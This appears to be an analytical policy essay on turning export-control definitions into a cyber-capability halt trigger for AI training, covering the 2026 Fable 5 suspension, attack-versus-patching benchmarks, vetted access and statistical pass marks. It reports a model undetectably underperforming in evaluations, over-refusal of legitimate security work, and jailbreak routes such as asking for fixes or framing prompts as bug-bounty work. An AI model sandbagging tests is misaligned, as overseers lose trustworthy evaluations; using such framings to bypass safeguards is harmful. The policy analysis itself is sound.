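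To judge whether training is defensive, BIS suggests asking who is receiving it, why, what it conveys, and what the recipients will do with it. Exercises in which one team attacks and another defends can qualify if their purpose is to find and fix weaknesses. Teaching a foreign organisation to exploit a particular flaw to support an attack does not qualify, though both kinds of training might include the same exploit.

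### Europe defines the purpose

The EU reached a similar result through new export rules, which the European Commission (2016) proposed partly to prevent the misuse of surveillance and intrusion systems in violation of human rights. The regulation that followed in 2021 defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people, by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

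The spyware on the journalist's laptop easily fits this definition, while Microsoft's Detours library and a program that patches a running server don't. Whether a penetration testing tool fits is at least arguable, but its usual purpose is to test a company's defences rather than to watch anyone. The word "covert" helps because it refers to what the watched person knows, which the 2013 definition didn't address. But the definition leaves out malware that destroys data or machinery without spying on anybody.

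The EU also still uses the function-based list. Its annex followed the Wassenaar list of December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). For cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list, the regulation requires a licence if the authorities tell an exporter that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The EU rules therefore consider both the purpose an item was designed for and its expected use.

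These tests work only when there is an export to examine. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation by journalists, reported that several EU governments had themselves used spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Korzak notes that they apparently did so without triggering the export control frameworks.

### Exemptions without a transfer

The 2013 definition did not separate defence from attack, and the Wassenaar states stopped trying to make it do so. They and the United States exempted defenders based on why someone sends an item, who receives it and whether the owner of the target has agreed. BIS says its two exclusions depend "on the end use and the end user". An exporter can often establish these facts, because a transfer has a recipient, a date and usually a contract.

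Only one of BIS's four questions has a checkable answer when it is asked about the training of a general-purpose AI model instead of a course for security staff. That question is what ability the training conveys, which the trigger already measures. Nobody can yet say who will use the model or what they will do with it. The developer can explain why it is training the model, but any developer can truthfully say that it wants to help defenders.

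An exemption for defensive purposes could have perverse results. GPT-5.6-Cyber would have a stronger claim to it than GPT-5.6 Sol because its customers are approved, even though it rarely refuses to help with an attack and Sol refuses more often. The developer would get permission to continue by describing its customers, although the model could be stolen before it reached any of them.

The owner's permission is an even worse basis for an exemption. Developers test models on their own servers or on systems set up for the test, so the owner of the target has nearly always agreed. If authorised break-ins didn't count, no model would meet the trigger until it broke into a system without permission.

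A drafter can still exempt some activities around the halt:

- **Reporting flaws.** By the time a developer halts training, its tests may have turned up many zero-days. It should be free to report them and to help the affected companies write patches. These reports have senders and recipients, so the Wassenaar definition of vulnerability disclosure would fit almost unchanged.
- **Using models that already exist.** A halt on further training doesn't have to take earlier models away from defenders. Rules on who may use them can depend on the user's identity, as the vetted-access programmes of AI companies do. Defenders would lose only the improvement that the next model would have brought, which may still matter if attackers can get a better model from a developer that hasn't stopped.
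- **Training for a named user.** An authority could license a developer to continue training above the threshold for a specific defensive project, with named users and a secure place to keep the model. The licence would supply the recipient and purpose that ordinary training lacks. It would suit a government's cyber defence agency better than a company that hopes to sell the model to millions of people.

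An exemption for a whole AI system could follow the note on software updates, part of which describes what the software is limited to doing. It would cover a system that can find and patch flaws but can't exploit them. A trigger based on exploits wouldn't apply to such a system anyway. An exemption would matter only for a model that can both patch and exploit flaws, and the Wassenaar method can't provide one until somebody asks to use the model.

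## Testing whether attack and defence separate in AI models

A trigger that applies to attack skill but not to defensive skill works only if someone can tell the two apart in a model. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether one model's behaviour was a security failure or ordinary bug-fixing. The dispute took two of the company's models off the market for almost three weeks.

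### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and reported a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy added that the cyber abilities of every leading model worried him, including those from other companies.

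On Friday, June 12, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Accounts of that day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes trying for hours to persuade the company, starting early that day, but a source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

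Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on items that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might obtain.

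Commerce named two models instead of using the intrusion software entries already in American law or any other description of a function. It also treated access over the internet as an export, although BIS had published three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not one. Lawfare called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released any technology to him. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

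### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a fuller public case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that a way around them was serious by Anthropic's own standard because the company had lobbied for governments to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model.

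Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic's control over its models. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to gain unauthorised access to the restricted Mythos model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. TechSpot relayed a report that Mythos had broken into the agency's classified systems in hours.

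Given that background, acting first was defensible. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls a sweeping suspension the conservative choice because officials can judge the technical merits later. A government can restore a product after withdrawing it, but withdrawing it late doesn't undo what a foreign intelligence service has already learned from it.

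But the government never published the standard the models had failed. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. In a letter of June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he had applied and whether other models still on sale had the same capability (Members of Congress, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had done the assessments, and that there had been no interagency review because none was required.

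Ten days before the directive, a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking cyber capability and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials would share results with developers at their discretion, and the order ruled out using the process for mandatory licensing.

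On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. These terms concern Anthropic's conduct, and the underlying model had the same capabilities on July 1 as on June 12.

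### "Fix this code"

At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text, read the research paper behind the dispute. Her account is in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. The researchers gave three Claude models some open source code with known flaws and some new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to do a security review but fixed the code when asked. The researchers then worked by hand through several steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the patches.

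Moussouris called this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, who find, fix and test in a loop every day. She thought removing the ability would inevitably make the model worse at repairing software. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers.

To fix a flaw, a model must first find it. If someone asks a model to repair the journalist's document viewer, the patch adds a check on the length of font names and is tested with a file that has an overlong font name. Anyone who reads the patch learns what a security review would have revealed, and the test file is the first step in building an attack. So the safeguard had distinguished between two requests for much the same information.

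This supports Moussouris's view that the request was normal defensive work. It also partly supports the government, because an attacker can ask a model to fix software he doesn't intend to repair.

Anthropic replied that the episode had revealed nothing special about Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

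The comparison shows that the flaws in the paper were easy ones. It doesn't show what the same approach would have drawn from Fable 5 on a hard target, where Mythos-class models are much stronger than Haiku. Anthropic says that the bypass reached only borderline requests and that its other safeguards would still have stopped a request for a serious attack. It adds that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is a reasonable answer, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the more than 80 security specialists who signed an open letter against the controls were relying on others' accounts of it.

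### Scoring the same models on attack and defence

Experiments can test Moussouris's claim that the two abilities can't be separated. The most direct test gives the same models the same flaws to find, exploit and patch. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) did this with 25 open source systems and 40 flaws, for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 each. One flaw, in a platform for AI developers called Lunary, let any user delete another organisation's projects because the program didn't check who owned them.

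Each flaw had three tasks. In Detect, the agent got the code without any hint and had to produce an exploit that worked on the current version but failed on a patched one. In Exploit, it got a description of the flaw and had to carry out a specified attack. In Patch, it got the description and had to stop that attack without breaking the program's other functions. For Lunary, a successful patch added one condition to a database command, requiring the project to belong to the user's organisation.

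Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents, each a model combined with software that lets it take actions, and allowed up to three attempts per task:

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI (o3) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom agent (o3) | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
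| Custom agent (GPT-4.1) | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Attack and defence appear to separate well. The three commercial coding agents patched almost everything but were far worse at exploiting, and the correlation between patching and exploiting scores across all eight agents is only about 0.1.

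But the table lists OpenAI's o3 with two different agents. With the custom agent it patched 35% of the flaws, and with OpenAI's own coding software it patched 90%, while its exploit score rose only from 37.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents' tools for reading and editing files help with patches and do little for exploits. If so, much of the gap between attack and defence came from the tools around the model. Among the five custom agents, which all had the same basic tools, the correlation between exploit and patch scores is about 0.8. This comparison is more relevant to a trigger that applies to the underlying model, and it suggests that the two skills rise together, though five models are too few to be sure.

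The models are also old, and they could barely find flaws without a hint. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer agents, using 920 real flaws in 139 open source projects. An agent had to find a flaw, write an input that triggered it, and then repair it. Shi and colleagues found that the agents were good at writing patches but struggled to find and trigger the flaws. This is partly because the median project had about 613,000 lines of code, while the median official fix changed seven lines in one file.

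Patching can therefore look almost solved when someone has already pointed to the flaw. *PatchBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on an older benchmark of 300 flaws that supplies the triggering input and a crash report. The model passed 97.3% of the tasks. The researchers suspected that the score overstated its skill because the official fixes were public and the model might have memorised them. A patch could also pass by suppressing one particular crash.

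### Why defence is harder to measure

For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted new flaws of 185 types in real open source projects and asked agents to audit and repair the code. They told the agents what the system did and which threats it faced, but not what kind of flaw to look for or how many places it affected. To pass, a patch had to block every exploit the researchers had written and leave the program's existing functions intact.

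One example is a file server that builds file paths from whatever a visitor types, so that a visitor can read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs to find only one place in the code where this happens, while the defender has to find every such place and keep downloads working, since the server is useless without them. A working exploit proves that an attack succeeded, but a patch that stops one exploit may leave a variant open.

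Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the 11 models. It passed on 67.1% of its attempts and solved 79.2% of the 250 tasks at least once in four tries. GPT-6 Astra, whose attack skills were strong enough for OpenAI to consider a Critical rating, came fourth with 64.2% of attempts passed, only three points behind. Strong attack skill therefore doesn't guarantee the best repairs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't measure attack, though, so their results can't show how closely a model's attack and repair scores track each other.

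If a halt limited defenders to existing models, they could still repair a good deal of code, even with cheap ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% of the time at about four cents an attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5.

### A contest for defensive systems

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed its AI Cyber Challenge around finding and fixing flaws. In the final, which ended in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help on widely used open source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. A system could score by submitting an input that triggered a flaw and a patch that removed it, without having to take control of the software. Together the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

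The contest shows that engineers can build a system that does defensive work without producing a usable attack. But the teams built their systems on commercial general-purpose language models, combined with older tools such as fuzzers. The restriction to defence came from the rules and the surrounding software. Someone with access to the same models could have asked them for exploits, so a halt trigger would have to be based on what the models can do.

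### Whether any task is useful only to attackers

The benchmarks suggest that finding flaws is the worst capability to use as a halt trigger, because attackers and defenders both need it and it is where defenders most often fall short. The remaining candidate is exploitation, which most people would call an attack.

Defenders also write exploits. In BountyBench, the Exploit task represents the work a company does to confirm that a reported flaw is real. Security staff can use *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 exploitation tasks based on real flaws, to check whether established protections still hold against AI attackers. Anthropic's classifiers treat requests to build exploit chains as clearly harmful, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to help approved customers build them.

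Defenders need full exploits less often than attackers do, though. An input that crashes the document viewer is normally enough for the viewer's maker to find and fix the flaw. An attacker who wants the journalist's messages must also defeat the address randomisation and the sandbox, and his code has to work reliably on a machine he doesn't control. Some defenders need the full exploit too, to show that a protection fails or to persuade a company to take a flaw seriously, but most repairs don't require one.

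A trigger on full exploits against protected targets would therefore catch skill that matters to nearly every technical attacker and to a minority of defenders. Model development also gives the boundary some support, since Opus 5 lagged Mythos 5 specifically in exploiting flaws. This is a difference of degree, which is enough for choosing where to set a trigger but not for claiming that a model above the line is an offensive model.

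### Sorting requests

AI developers mostly avoid the problem by judging the request or the customer and leaving the skill in the model. The first method is to train the model to refuse. In BountyBench, OpenAI's coding software refused 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, although all the work was legitimate research. In the custom agent, o3 refused only 0.37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think the instructions caused the difference, because the custom agent's prompt described a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty. An attacker could probably use the same description to avoid refusals.

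The classifiers on Fable 5 are harder to bypass. Anthropic sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful, and classes searching for vulnerabilities as ambiguous. For Fable 5 it blocks ambiguous and harmful requests, along with a wide "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users, but reasoned that a bypass would then most likely let through something harmless. It says this was true of all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June.

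The policy hindered the people it was meant to help. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security workers couldn't get Fable 5 to do basic defensive tasks at launch, which became a running joke among them. After the dispute, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

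Blocking also affects the measurements. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted a task as failed if the model's provider declined the request, so a low repair score may reflect a strict filter as well as a weak model, and may not show that the model is poor at defence.

Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The scale would have helped in June, when the two sides had no shared way to rate the bypass. But it measures a hole in the safeguards, and its first criterion, like Amazon's threshold for uplift, has a baseline that changes as existing tools change.

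### Choosing the customers

Vetted access depends on a judgment about the user, much as the Wassenaar exemptions do. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners in April 2026 so that they could repair important software before attackers found the flaws. About 40 more American software companies received access later. Anthropic then sent the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it.

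Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more organisations to the list, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post reported that the episode damaged trust before Fable 5 was released. A broad list helps more defenders, but each added organisation also gives attackers another way to gain access.

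OpenAI's vetted programme, Daybreak, offered similar help with finding and patching flaws, and the June controls did not apply to it. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not consider the process quite optimal.

Small defenders are the most likely to be missing from such lists. The June 2 executive order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organizations need the help more than the large technology and financial firms that received Mythos first, and they have fewer people to apply for it.

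## Turning the wording into a measurement

A customs officer who doubts an exporter's description of a product can open the box, read the manual and run the software. A model in training has no manual, and nobody can tell what it can do by inspecting its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Someone has to give the model tasks and count how many it solves. If the trigger is that the model takes control of at least N of the M fully patched systems tested, the drafter still has to specify which systems to use, how hard the testers should try, what happens when the score is close, and who runs the test.

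OpenAI faced these questions in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyber capability. On August 7, it announced, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the rating. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold.

### Tasks that stand for the function

The Critical threshold concerns zero-days and attacks on hardened systems. Tests on such systems are slow and produce few results, so developers start with benchmarks. One benchmark OpenAI used is ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets the source code, a short description of each flaw and the official fix. A grader records how far the model gets, and one complete exploit in five attempts earns full marks.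 Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the test supplies the flaw, whereas an attacker who wants a zero-day has to find one. OpenAI also suspected that Astra's training data included information about these old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one.

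Whether such a success should count depends on the purpose of the test. ExploitGym gives credit only if an AI judge confirms that the exploit used the intended flaw. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but it should matter for a trigger about fully patched systems, where published flaws are already fixed and remembering them is little help. On ExploitGym, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and Sol 30.3%.

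To avoid contamination, OpenAI built a new set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100%, since the newer flaws could also be harder. The new set still separates the two models much better than the old one did.

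A drafter can copy the method used to build this set instead of naming a benchmark in the trigger. A trigger that named ExploitBench would already be useless for comparing new models, and OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used for the High level because its models had saturated them. A test defined as "serious flaws in listed software, made public after the model's training data ends" can be refreshed as new flaws are published. The supply is limited, though, and results on a set drawn from one browser engine are little evidence of how a model would do against databases or phones.

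OpenAI's security experts ran the tests closest to the Critical wording. They gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and supervised it without contributing ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then realised their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

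The browser result fits a definition based on access rules, because the attacker starts as an outsider. The operating system result fits less well, because the attacker already has an account on the machine. A drafter who wants the operating system result to count would have to write the trigger to cover gains in access from any starting point.

Irregular, an outside company, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did take over a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that test.

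Irregular's figures also show that difficulty labels can be unreliable. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. Astra did better on the hard challenges (39%) than on the medium ones (30%). A trigger that depends on "hard" tasks would therefore rely on a prediction of which tasks are hard for a model.

Astra succeeded 52% of the time on Irregular's smaller tasks in evading detection, and Sol 51%. Evading monitoring tools is one of the two ways software can meet the first condition of the Wassenaar definition. A test based only on evasion would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

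### How hard the testers try

OpenAI's experts and Irregular disagreed about hardened targets, perhaps partly because they put in different amounts of effort. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are other instances of the model working on parts of the problem. Irregular tested without access to the public internet. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened", which would be another problem with leaving that word undefined.

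Even the number of attempts can decide the result. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks with one attempt at each and 68.7% with four. If the pass mark were 60%, Sol's result would depend on the number of attempts, which a drafter could easily leave out. Astra would pass either way, with 88.0% and 99.2%.

The public version of Astra refuses even to write demonstration exploits, but OpenAI removed the safeguards for the cyber tests. It published each model's best score across reasoning settings.

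The text of a trigger should require testing without refusals and with the best tools available, and it should state the number of attempts and the budget in hours or money. The budget should reflect what a serious attacker would spend. An intelligence service could easily spend the 41 hours that Astra needed for the browser, so a test that stopped after an afternoon would miss that ability.

No budget helps if the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

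### The pass mark

OpenAI published no pass mark for cyber capability. It listed the results and wrote that, based on them, it believed Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's biology tests do have numerical thresholds. In one test, models correct errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates, and Astra scored 48.4%. OpenAI relied on internal discussion and outside experts to set thresholds for its four tests of the Critical level in biology. It called three of those thresholds difficult to set, and Astra fell short of all four.

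Judgment has some advantages over a numerical threshold. An official applying a threshold to ExploitBench would have had to accept the 100% score, while OpenAI's staff could discount it and look for better evidence. But others could have judged the same evidence differently. The Critical wording refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI gave details of successes against one browser and one operating system. A developer eager to keep training could have cited Irregular's results and rated Astra High. OpenAI chose the stricter reading even though it was somewhat to its disadvantage, but a halt trigger can't depend on every developer doing so.

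The threshold for a halt should be fairly low on a set of recent, difficult flaws, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works. A model that can exploit 39% of recent serious flaws in a browser engine is alarming, even though 39% is usually a failing grade on a school exam. Even a high score on old flaws proves little.

### "Cannot rule out" as a rule

Whatever the mark, a test with few tasks gives an uncertain result. Take an invented example. A trigger sets the pass mark at 60%, testers give a model 20 tasks, and it solves 14, or 70%. The model might have been lucky with these 20. A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the share solved (*p*), the number of tasks (*n*) and a constant, *z* = 1.96:

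(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, this comes to 0.6678 ± 0.1867, or about 48% to 85%. The 60% pass mark lies inside that range, so the test does not establish whether the model is above or below it.

The text of the trigger has to settle what happens then. Under a rule that requires proof of capability, training stops only if the whole interval is above 60%. Since the interval starts at 48%, training continues. Under a rule that requires proof of absence, training stops unless the whole interval is below 60%. Since it reaches 85%, training stops. The same model with the same score gets opposite results:

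| Tasks solved out of 20 (invented) | 95% interval | Halt only if capability is proved | Halt unless absence is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18% to 57% | Continue | Continue |
| 8 | 22% to 61% | Continue | Halt |
| 14 | 48% to 85% | Continue | Halt |
| 16 | 58% to 92% | Continue | Halt |
| 17 | 64% to 95% | Halt | Halt |

The rules give different results for every score from 8 to 16, so choosing between them matters more than moving the pass mark by a few points.

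In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI applied the proof-of-absence rule by judgment, without an interval, and as a result paused some of its work on Astra. The firm finding that the model was Critical came 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for that proof, it would have worked on Astra for most of August without the extra precautions.

Requiring proof of capability also lets a developer avoid a halt by running a small test. With only five tasks, even a model that solved all of them would have an interval starting at about 57%, so a trigger set at 60% could never fire. Under the proof-of-absence rule, a single success in five would be enough for a halt, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger test. If a model solved 140 of 200 tasks, the interval would be roughly 63% to 76%, and both rules would require a halt.

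The proof-of-absence rule will sometimes halt a harmless model, along with everything else that model was learning, because the test was too small to clear it. This is a serious drawback when good tasks are scarce. Realistic tests are the scarcest, and even a perfect record on two targets gives an interval for the success rate that starts at about 34%. The rule still seems the better choice for a halt trigger, provided that the text specifies how much further testing would end the doubt. Otherwise a halt could last indefinitely because nobody had agreed on what would clear the model.

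The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is calculated as if the tasks were a random sample of everything the trigger covers, but 20 flaws from one browser engine are not such a sample. A narrow interval from unrepresentative tasks can be worse than a wide interval from representative ones.

### Estimating the risk instead

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argue that no single benchmark can determine whether a model has crossed an intolerable risk threshold. Evaluations usually test narrow skills and establish only the minimum a model can do. Jackson and colleagues also object that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs, with vague qualifiers and unclear baselines. Most don't specify whether they are rating the model alone or in the hands of an expert.

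They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. An analyst would build one in roughly this order:

1. Break the threshold down into variables, such as the quality of an attack or the speed of the defenders, and list the states each can take.
2. Draw arrows from each variable to the ones it influences.
3. Assign probabilities, using benchmarks, records of past attacks and expert opinion. An estimate that an expert is more confident about counts like a larger sample of data.
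4. Check the network, for instance by asking whether it would have predicted known incidents.
5. Update it as evidence arrives, and read off the probability that the threshold has been crossed.

Their case study is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious message. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked links in messages from a fully automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing.

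A small network can combine those two figures with other numbers, which are invented here. Suppose half of all phishing messages are expert-level, and a company's filter stops 60% of these and 80% of the ordinary ones. The chance that an employee clicks is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.54 plus 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.12, or 12%. If a new AI model raises the share of expert-level messages to 90%, the chance rises to about 20%. If the company then buys a filter that stops 90% of expert-level messages, the chance falls to about 5%.

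The calculation makes each assumption visible, so people can argue about the filter and the messages separately. But such a network would make a poor halt trigger, because the risk fell from 20% to 5% while the model's ability stayed the same, and a developer facing a halt would have an incentive to assume good filters. A threshold based on forecasts of harm has the same problem.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on attacks that use AI is scarce, and that security industry reports may exaggerate threats that help sell products. They built only small illustrative networks, and concluded that no standard method yet exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. They also think that society must decide when a risk becomes intolerable, and that statistics cannot settle the question. For a halt trigger, a network is probably best used to choose the pass mark beforehand,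 so that testers can apply it without revisiting the forecast each time.

### A line that nobody outside can see

The US government has taken a different approach from the companies and the Wassenaar states. Executive Order 14409 of June 2 doesn't define the "advanced cyber capabilities" that its classified benchmarking is meant to measure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

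The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares these models to the dual-use technologies that the Wassenaar Arrangement covers. But exporters can read the Wassenaar lists, whereas Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that officials had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, although the order did not classify that part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

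Keeping the test tasks secret has advantages. Public tasks end up in training data, as the ExploitBench result suggests, and a developer that knows the tasks can train its model to pass or to fail. Publishing tasks built on unpatched flaws would also help attackers.

But these reasons justify hiding only the tasks, not the function, the pass mark or the decision rule. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* reports the objection that most laboratory staff lack security clearances, so researchers may not know whether the order covers the model they are training. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result. That secrecy is tolerable when the consequence is a request for early access, but a developer can't plan around a halt if it doesn't know what triggers it.

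Another problem is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have the necessary security facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The NSA also has its own interest in these models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme and that its deputy director would not name the participating companies.

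Developers have the best access to their models and know best how to get good results from them, but they lose money if training stops. An outside tester has less at stake but may get less out of the model, which could explain the difference between the results of OpenAI's experts and Irregular. It would be sensible for the developer to run the full test with outsiders present, and for the outsiders to then repeat part of it.

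Independent assessors with American clearances would still not reassure China, or perhaps France. The Wassenaar states negotiated in private, but they produced a public text that each government can apply for itself. If a benchmark is classified, other governments learn only the result. They can't tell whether the testers tried hard, whether the threshold has changed since last year, or whether officials set it to spare their own country's companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the American approach as part of a shift that is taking the question of who may use these models out of open politics.

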